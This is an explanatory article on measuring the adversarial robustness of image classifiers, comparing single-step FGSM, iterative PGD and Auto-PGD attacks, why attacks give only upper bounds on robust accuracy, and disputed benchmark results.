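# Single-Step, Iterative and Second-Order Attacks in Measuring Neural Network Robustness

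## What an attack measures

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Changing the pixel values of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice can make the network give it an absurd label. Szegedy and co-authors reported this in 2013, and researchers call the altered images adversarial examples.

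Ordinary testing is bad at finding this weakness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a system that fails one time in a billion has about a 99.9% chance of getting through a million random trials without a failure. Researchers therefore run an attack, a procedure that searches for a harmful change to each test image, and count the images for which it finds none. That count depends on how good the search was as well as on the network.

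### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is just a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_k(x)$ for $k$ classes, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

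Write $y$ for the true class. The margin over a rival class $j$ is $m_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x)$, and the network gets the image wrong as soon as one of its margins is negative. Training uses a smoother measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. A line of algebra expresses it in margins:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j(x)}\Big)$$

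The loss rises as the margins shrink, which is why attackers try to raise it. But a high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. If a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.2 however the remaining 0.7 is divided. The answer is right if the other nine classes share it evenly, but wrong if one of them gets 0.4.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the image. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The gradient is exact at $x$ but less reliable further away.

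### How big a change is

A norm measures the size of the perturbation $\delta$, the list of changes an attack makes to the pixels. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm the perturbation may have.

The choice of norm determines which changes an attack can make. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. Changing only one pixel, from black to white, gives a norm of 1 in both cases. Only the first change fits within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and only the second fits within an L2 budget of 1.

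Neither norm models human vision faithfully, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Real attackers need not respect either norm. Carlini and colleagues defend the convention by arguing that a network that fails inside a small norm ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too, although a network that passes this test may still fail under those threats.

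### The two quantities

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For a single image, that means finding the worst margin the budget allows:

$$m^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{j \neq y} \; \big(z_y(x+\delta) - z_j(x+\delta)\big)$$

The image counts as robust if $m^*(x)$ is positive. In practice, many attacks maximise $L(x+\delta, y)$ subject to $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, a smoother problem that Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) state in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*.

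Minimum distortion turns the question round. It drops the fixed budget and asks for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

$$d^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_j(x+\delta) \ge z_y(x+\delta) \ \text{for some } j \neq y$$

(The perturbed image must also have valid pixel values in both problems, and a tie counts as an error. An image that the network already gets wrong has a minimum distortion of zero.)

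Knowing the minimum distortion $d^*(x)$ for every image gives robust accuracy at any budget $\varepsilon$, which is the share of images with $d^*(x) > \varepsilon$. Plotting this share as $\varepsilon$ increases from zero produces the curve that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the robustness–perturbation curve. It starts at clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, and never rises. Papers often report the mean or median minimum distortion instead, which loses information. For example, a few images with enormous distortions can raise the mean without changing robust accuracy at the budget of interest.

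### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds when the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the network predicts the wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. With $k$ classes, the untargeted minimum distortion of an image is therefore the smallest of its $k-1$ targeted minimum distortions.

A white-box attack has full access to the network under test, including its weights and therefore its gradients. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another. The white-box setting is in principle the harsher test. Carlini and colleagues recommend it because robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, but not the reverse.

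Attacks also differ in how often they compute the gradient. A single-step attack computes it once, at the original image, and takes one step. The standard example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). An iterative attack takes many steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size limit, while the older L-BFGS attack searches for a small perturbation that makes the model predict a chosen class.

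The number of steps is easy to confuse with the order of an attack, which concerns the kind of information each step uses. Near the image, the loss is roughly

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $g$ is the input gradient and $H$ is the input Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place. A first-order attack uses only the slope, $g$. A second-order attack also uses the curvature in $H$. PGD with a thousand steps is still first-order. For an MNIST image $H$ has $784 \times 784$ entries, over 600,000, so writing it out in full is expensive even for tiny pictures.

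Adversarial training, the most common defence in this literature, runs an attack during training and updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote this as a single problem, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)$. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation over the weights $\theta$ is the training.

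### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Suppose an attack on image $x$ finds a perturbation of size $d_a(x)$ that fools the network. That perturbation is one of the candidates over which the minimum in $d^*(x)$ ranges, so $d_a(x) \ge d^*(x)$. If the attack finds nothing, set $d_a(x)$ to infinity and the inequality still holds. Now every image with $d^*(x) > \varepsilon$ also has $d_a(x) > \varepsilon$, and counting images gives

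$$\underbrace{\text{share with } d^*(x) > \varepsilon}_{\text{true robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\text{share with } d_a(x) > \varepsilon}_{\text{what the attack reports}}$$

The argument does not depend on how the attack works. A perturbation counts equally whether it comes from a single gradient step, a thousand steps or a different network, as long as it stays within the budget and fools the network under test.

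A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable, and anyone can check this by feeding it the altered image. A failed attack is inconclusive. There may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one because it stopped at a poor local optimum, ran for too few steps, or followed gradients that point the wrong way (gradient masking). Trying every perturbation is generally computationally infeasible. Scionis and colleagues therefore complain that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the score alone can't show which.

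Even a weak software implementation of an attack can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attack implementations by how close each one came to the best result from all the attacks they tried, with 100% as a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one version of APGD, a variant of PGD with an adaptive step size, scored 90.9%. The same attack from another library scored 26%. The researchers attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

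Formal verification, unlike an attack, covers all allowed perturbations at once, so the share of images it certifies is a lower bound on robust accuracy. That bound can be loose too. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that a verifier that relies on crude approximations will fail to certify some robust images.

### How loose the bound can be

On small networks, a verifier can sometimes determine for every image whether an adversarial example exists within a given perturbation budget, which shows how many an attack missed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* for four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist a different L-infinity budget. They reported error rates; the table shows the corresponding accuracies.

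| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy according to PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD's estimate was nearly exact in the first row but overstated robustness by almost ten points in the last. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the image's minimum distortion was close to the budget. This is expected, since adversarial examples then occupy only a small part of the allowed region.

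An attack can also overestimate the smallest distortion needed to fool a network. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and compared the targeted distortions found by a strong iterative attack with the provable minimum found by a verifier. Even on a network this small, the verifier finished only 38 of 90 cases under L-infinity. In those cases, the true minimum was on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's result. In many individual cases across the experiments it was 30% or 40% smaller, because gradient descent had settled in the wrong local minimum. The average error is respectable for a heuristic search, but without the verifier nobody would have known which images had the much larger errors.

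The gaps between attacks can be larger. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports L2 results for an MNIST network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks. PGD's upper bound on robust accuracy was over 22 points higher than the bound from the paper's own attack. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found much smaller differences when it corrected PGD for three causes of overestimation on networks trained to be provably robust. The corrections changed measured accuracy by only 0.58 to 1.61 points and in one case brought it within 0.46 points of the verified lower bound.

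### What this does to a comparison

In the results above, the overstatement of robust accuracy ranged from a fraction of a point to more than twenty points, depending on the network, the budget and the attack. An attack that overstated every network's robust accuracy by the same amount would still rank the networks correctly, but these results give no reason to expect a uniform error.

In an invented example, two networks are tested on the same images at the same budget. Under a weak attack, network A has 60% accuracy and network B has 45%. Under a strong attack, A has 20% and B has 40%. A is therefore ahead by 15 points under the weak attack but behind by 20 under the strong one.

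The two tests are consistent because each gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The weak test showed that A's true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and the stronger test lowered that bound to 20%. B's is at most 40%. The weak test was less informative about A than about B, and a reader who saw only its results would have wrongly chosen A as the network to trust for 40% robust accuracy, which A cannot reach.

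The strong test is much better evidence than the weak one that B is the more robust network, but it isn't proof. A third attack might reduce B's accuracy to 10% and leave A's at 20%. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) therefore defines a ranking only relative to a fixed reference evaluation, with a stated attack configuration, norm, budget and set of inputs. It does not treat even AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of four attacks, as ground truth. Proving that B is more robust would require a lower bound on B's robust accuracy. If a verifier certified 25% of the test images for B, no future attack could put A ahead again, because A's robust accuracy is at most 20%. Without such a certificate, ranking B higher assumes that the strong attack came about as close to the true robust accuracy on B as it did on A.

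## One gradient step and many: FGSM and projected gradient descent

FGSM, which takes the least computation of any white-box attack in common use, moves every pixel by the full budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* because the L-BFGS attack was too slow to generate adversarial examples continually during training. PGD takes tens to thousands of times as much computation as FGSM, and how much it improves on FGSM depends on how the loss curves between the original image and the edge of the budget.

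### Deriving the single step

Drop the curvature term from the approximation to the loss, so that a perturbation changes it by $g^\top \delta$. The attacker then wants $g^\top\delta$ to be as large as possible while no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The L-infinity norm limits each pixel separately, so the problem splits into one small problem per pixel: choose $\delta_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to maximise $g_i\delta_i$. The answer is to go all the way, up if brightening the pixel raises the loss and down if it lowers it:

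$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad g^\top\delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

The FGSM image is therefore $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, with pixel values clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

Taking the sign discards the sizes of the derivatives. Pixels with derivatives of 5 and 0.0001 both move by $\varepsilon$. This makes sense under an L-infinity budget, because moving the second pixel as well doesn't increase the perturbation's norm. It does increase the L2 norm, and for an L2 budget the same derivation gives $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, a step along the gradient.

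### Where one step is exact

For binary logistic regression, FGSM is the best attack possible. Label the two classes $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let the classifier compute a single score, $w^\top x + b$, whose sign is its answer. The margin is $m = y(w^\top x + b)$ and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is the cross-entropy formula with only one rival class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{y}{1+e^{m}}\, w$$

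The fraction varies in size from one image to another but never changes sign, so the FGSM step is always $\delta = -\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The new margin is

$$y\big(w^\top (x - \varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) + b\big) = m - \varepsilon\, w^\top \mathrm{sign}(w) = m - \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

No allowed perturbation can lower it further, because $|w^\top\delta| \le \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ whenever no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. One gradient therefore gives both quantities needed for an evaluation. The image is robust exactly when $m > \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and its minimum distortion is $m/\|w\|_1$, provided no pixel reaches pure black or white on the way.

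Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Since the step is optimal, the 1% of images still classified correctly is the classifier's exact robust accuracy at that budget, not just an upper bound.

FGSM is not always exact for a linear model with more than two classes. With weights $w_j$ for each class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is $\sum_{j \ne y} p_j (w_j - w_y)$, a weighted sum of the directions toward all the other classes, and the sign of this sum may not be the best step toward any one of them. An exact attack on a linear model with ten classes would compute nine steps, one for each incorrect class, and keep the best.

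### The 2014 results and the linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM caused high error rates in several undefended classifiers. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a shallow softmax classifier (logistic regression for several classes) misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%.

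An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 is a visible change on MNIST, but the researchers argued that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read the perturbed digits. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 isn't directly comparable with the 8/255 (about 0.03) that later CIFAR-10 papers adopted, because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so they weren't on the 0-to-1 scale used elsewhere.

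Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude attack works because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Suppose a linear unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$. Perturbing each input by $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, changes the unit's output by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect on the output therefore grows in proportion to $n$, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$.

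For example, suppose the weights on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image all have size 0.1, and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. If the perturbation's signs match those of the weights, the output changes by $0.25 \times 0.1 \times 784 = 19.6$. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by $0.25 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.7$. The first change is 28 times as large, although both perturbations have the same size in every pixel.

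Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Maxout units and rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero) are piecewise linear. When the researchers moved one MNIST image along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits, the curves were conspicuously piecewise linear, and the image stayed misclassified over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Different classifiers also tended to make the same mistakes. On images that fooled both the maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, as one would expect if both had learned roughly the same linear function.

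They also trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of ordinary and FGSM images, recomputing the FGSM images as the weights changed. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with a random $\pm\varepsilon$ added to each pixel hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%, which fits the cancellation argument. (The 17.9% comes from the same attack that supplied the training images, so it says little about how the network would fare against PGD.)

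These experiments are good evidence that near-linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples. They don't show that the loss is linear all the way to the edge of the budget, as it must be for FGSM to measure robustness accurately. Later results suggest that it often isn't. Mądry and colleagues attacked a wide CIFAR-10 network that had ordinary training. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. They also found adversarial perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image, and the correlation with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew.

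### What the linear approximation leaves out

Where the loss has second derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives the exact error of the approximation. Writing $s = \mathrm{sign}(g)$, the loss after an FGSM step is

$$L(x+\varepsilon s, y) = L(x,y) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, s^\top H(x + t\varepsilon s)\, s \quad \text{for some } t \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

FGSM does not account for the last term, the remainder. The linear gain grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the remainder grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2$, so tripling $\varepsilon$ triples the linear gain and multiplies the remainder by about nine. A single step can therefore be a decent attack at small $\varepsilon$ and a poor one at large $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues found that at small $\varepsilon$ the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD.

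(A ReLU network has kinks, where the second derivative doesn't exist. The same error can then be written as $\int_0^1 (\nabla_x L(x+t\delta, y) - g)^\top \delta \, dt$, which adds up how far the gradient has drifted from its starting value along the path. A kink counts as a sudden drift.)

A negative remainder can cancel the gain completely. Imagine that the margin depends only on the distance $d$ moved in the FGSM direction:

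$$m(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - 5d & \text{for } 0 \le d \le 0.4 \\ -1 + 10(d - 0.4) & \text{for } d > 0.4 \end{cases}$$

The margin falls from 1, reaches zero at $d = 0.2$ and its minimum of $-1$ at $d = 0.4$, then rises to zero again at $d = 0.5$. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM tests $d = 0.3$, where the margin is $-0.5$, and succeeds. With a budget of 0.6, it tests $d = 0.6$, where the margin is 1, and fails. The larger budget still allows the perturbation that worked before, so the image can't have become more robust. FGSM fails because it tests only the point at $d = 0.6$.

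Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.7$. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray. A classifier can give that gray image only one label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%.

Overshooting is easy to fix by trying several shorter distances along the FGSM direction. This takes extra forward passes but no new gradients. In the example, trying $d = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 0.6$ would find the error.

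The harder problem is that the right direction may itself change. Take two pixels, with changes $a$ and $b$, and suppose that the margin is

$$m(a,b) = 1 - 2a + b - 12ab$$

With a budget of 0.3, FGSM raises $a$ and lowers $b$, because the slopes at the origin are $-2$ for $a$ and $+1$ for $b$. That gives $m(0.3, -0.3) = 1.18$, a bigger margin than at the start. Shorter steps in the same direction also fail, since the margin never goes below about 0.81 along that line. Yet the image isn't robust, because the margin at the corner $(0.3, 0.3)$ is $-0.38$. FGSM misses this corner because of the term $-12ab$, which makes raising $b$ lower the margin once $a$ exceeds $1/12$ but contributes nothing to the gradient at the origin.

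### Projected gradient descent

The natural remedy is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did this in the basic iterative method, also called iterated FGSM, which starts from the original image. The version of PGD that Mądry and colleagues made standard adds a random start. Despite its name, PGD increases the loss. With a budget $\varepsilon$ and a step size $\alpha$, it runs as follows.

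1. Choose a random starting perturbation $\delta^{(0)}$ by drawing each pixel's change uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the input gradient $g^{(t)}$ at the current image, $x + \delta^{(t)}$.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign, which gives $\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(t)})$.
4. Project back into the budget. For L-infinity this means clipping each pixel's change to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and then clipping the pixel itself to the range from 0 to 1.
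5. Check whether the network now gives a wrong answer. If it does, stop; otherwise keep a record of the best perturbation so far and return to step 2.
6. When the steps run out, restart from a new random point. The attack has succeeded on the image if any run has.

If the start is the original image, $\alpha$ equals $\varepsilon$ and there is only one step, this is FGSM.

In the one-dimensional example, the search starts at $d = 0$ and takes steps of 0.1. The margin falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, which counts as an error under the convention for ties, and the third step brings it to $-0.5$. The same steps succeed whether the budget is 0.3 or 0.6. If the search continues with the larger budget, it reaches the bottom at $d = 0.4$ and can then only alternate between that point and a neighbour 0.1 away. The last point it visits may therefore be worse than an earlier one, which is why step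 5 keeps a record.

PGD also solves the two-pixel example. From the origin, the first step of 0.1 leads to $(0.1, -0.1)$. The slope for $b$ has changed sign there, so the next steps increase $b$, passing through $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0.3, 0.1)$ to reach $(0.3, 0.2)$, where the margin is $-0.12$. The search takes four gradients, and only the last three provide useful information about $b$.

The number of steps and the step size must be chosen together to suit the budget $\varepsilon$, because their product limits how far a pixel can move. A pixel that starts at $-\varepsilon$ and needs to reach $+\varepsilon$ must travel $2\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps of 0.01, which allows a total movement of only 0.4, so such a pixel would get no further than $+0.1$. With 100 steps it could cross the whole range, which may be part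 of why their 100-step attack was stronger.

Whether an attack with many steps should use the sign of the gradient is open to dispute. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, compared iterated FGSM with the L-BFGS attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet photographs. At equal perturbation, iterated FGSM needed the most iterations, which they attributed partly to the imprecision that taking the sign introduces. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) found that steps along the raw gradient made a stronger attack early in the search, but that signed steps, which change the pixels more, did well later. The paper therefore uses the raw gradient for only the first two steps of a 100-step attack and signed steps for the rest.

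### Do all the climbs end at the same height?

PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, but a much higher one could be close by. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on each image from random points around it, and the loss rose in much the same way each time and levelled off quickly. In another experiment, they took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each. The final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers for both normally and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

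The runs ended at different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So there seem to be a great many maxima, all about equally high.

From this they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack, and an evaluator needs to run only PGD. They also trained networks with PGD and tested them with other gradient attacks, which generally did no better than the strongest PGD runs.

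The conjecture is plausible as a rule of thumb, but the evidence for it has gaps. Mądry and colleagues noted that their experiments don't rule out isolated maxima with much larger values. If at least 3 in every 100,000 starting points led to such a maximum, 100,000 runs would have found it with 95% probability. But in an image with 784 pixels, a box that covers 98% of every pixel's range takes up less than one seven-millionth of the allowed region. A maximum could therefore be hard to hit at random without being confined to a tiny patch in any ordinary sense.

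Two runs can reach similar losses even though only one causes a misclassification. This can happen when an image is near the decision boundary, because the runs can end slightly to either side of it. It happened often enough to matter on the adversarially trained MNIST network. Each gradient count in the table is the number of steps multiplied by the number of runs.

| Attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
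|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The attack with 2,000 gradients found adversarial examples for 3.9% of the test images on which the 40-gradient attack had failed, and accuracy was still dropping when the experiment stopped. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

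Square Attack, which uses no gradients, later beat PGD-type attacks on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had published. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the network with Square Attack and their own Auto-PGD (APGD). The network's accuracy was 90.57% under one run of Auto-PGD, 89.40% under five runs, and 88.56% under one run of Square Attack.

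This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but it does undercut the hope that withstanding first-order attacks would be an even stronger guarantee against attackers with less information. The likely explanation is in the network's first layer, which Mądry and colleagues found had turned into a few threshold filters that output zero for any pixel darker than some cutoff. A pixel just below the cutoff has a derivative of zero through such a filter, so PGD gets no signal to move it, even though a change well within the budget would push it across. Random search can still find that change because it doesn't use gradients.

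The accuracy measured under PGD also depends on which loss the attack maximizes. The landscape experiments used cross-entropy, but on some defended networks another loss gives a far lower accuracy with the same number of gradient computations.

### Choosing the step size

Restarts and extra steps can't make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, varying only the step size. Each attack used 100 steps, five runs and the cross-entropy loss. The table shows the accuracies for five of these networks, named after the researchers who trained them. The perturbation budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

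| Network | Step $\varepsilon/10$ | Step $\varepsilon/4$ | Step $2\varepsilon$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and co-authors, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Wong and co-authors, MNIST | 87.16% | 87.40% | 90.19% | 84.74% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Mustafa and co-authors, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |

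The step size hardly matters for the first two networks, but it changes the measured robustness of Zhang and Wang's by about ten points. Their network looks about five points more robust than Carmon and co-authors' with steps of $\varepsilon/4$, but about six points less robust with steps of $2\varepsilon$.

A step size of $2\varepsilon$ sometimes works well, which is surprising because a step that long moves a pixel from anywhere in its allowed range to one of the two ends. The search therefore jumps between corners of the allowed region and never settles. Croce and Hein describe it as an informed random search, and suspect that it does better than smaller steps where a defence has made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent.

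Auto-PGD removes the choice. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, which explore the whole region, and halves them when progress stalls. The algorithm decides whether to halve at fixed checkpoints, and with 100 iterations these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
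- the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving, the search jumps back to the best point it has found and continues from there. If it halves at every checkpoint, the step shrinks from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/128$. Each update also has some momentum. If $z^{(k+1)}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from $x^{(k)}$, Auto-PGD moves to

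$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,\big(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}\big) + 0.25\,\big(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big)$$

where $P$ is the projection back into the budget. The user sets only the number of iterations, and the checkpoints scale with it, so a longer run explores for longer before it begins to refine.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on each network, using the three step sizes in the table with and without momentum. Auto-PGD outperformed the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks where the $2\varepsilon$ step did best. The average gain was modest. The most reliable fixed version, which used momentum and steps of $\varepsilon/4$, left an average accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD.

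Two forms of Auto-PGD went into AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still relies on to evaluate a new kind of network.

### Cycles, cost and a disputed comparison

Doldo and colleagues used the main weakness of fixed steps to save computation. If PGD starts at the original image and moves in steps of $\varepsilon/4$, each pixel's change can take only nine values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ (a few more if the pixel hits black or white along the way). The number of possible perturbations is therefore huge but finite, and without momentum each one determines the next. So the search must eventually return to an earlier perturbation, and from then on it repeats the same loop.

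This could in principle take longer than the age of the universe, but it often takes fewer than a hundred steps. The typical loop has two points, both on the boundary of the allowed region, with the nearest adversarial example just outside. The gradient points outward toward that example, the projection pulls the search back, and the signed steps alternate between sides, as they do around $d = 0.4$ in the one-dimensional example.

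Doldo and colleagues store a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stop the attack as soon as one recurs. Stopping early doesn't change the result, because the remaining steps would only revisit points that have already failed. They tested the method on 12 defended networks with up to 1,000 steps per image. On a large ImageNet network, it reduced the number of gradients for the whole test from 29.1 million to 2.7 million, and robust accuracy stayed at 58.15%. Across the five ImageNet networks, the savings ranged from 42% to 92%. On two of the four CIFAR-100 networks, however, the search rarely looped within 1,000 steps, so the method saved less than 2% of the gradients.

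Their step counts also show that PGD uses nearly all its computation on images it never fools. On the images it fooled, the median number of steps was 3 for 11 of the 12 networks and 2 for the other. Three steps of $\varepsilon/4$ can't move any pixel by more than $0.75\varepsilon$, so at least half of those images had adversarial examples well inside the budget of $\varepsilon$. An attack that checks after every step and stops when it succeeds therefore saves a lot of computation on weak networks and much less on strong ones, but several popular software libraries ran every step regardless.

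In the same paper, Doldo and colleagues dispute the advantage of Auto-PGD. On seven CIFAR networks, they gave PGD with cycle detection 500 steps and Auto-PGD 500 iterations with five random restarts. Accuracy was lower under PGD on five of the networks, by 7 to 12 points on four of those. They concluded that plain PGD is often the stronger attack.

One of the seven networks, the CIFAR-10 network of Carmon et al., appears in both papers. The two papers report different numbers for it, although the budget and the clean accuracy of 89.69% are the same.

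| Source | PGD, step $\varepsilon/4$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 61.86% | 61.47% |
| Doldo and colleagues | 62.02% | 69.35% |

The two PGD results are almost identical, but the Auto-PGD results differ by nearly eight points. The 61.47% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a run that stops at 69.35% has missed adversarial examples that the same algorithm found elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD differently, although they say they used AutoAttack's own implementation. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the other large gaps in their comparison are weak evidence against the algorithm.

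Doldo and colleagues have a stronger objection to the original comparison. Croce and Hein gave PGD a fixed number of steps per run, so any run caught in a loop wasted its remaining steps. A fairer baseline would jump to a new random start as soon as a loop appeared. Doldo and colleagues tried this too, and it lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.34 points on any of the seven networks. That is slightly smaller than the average gain Croce and Hein reported for Auto-PGD, and for networks like Carmon and co-authors', the choice between the two attacks changes the measured accuracy by a fraction of a point.

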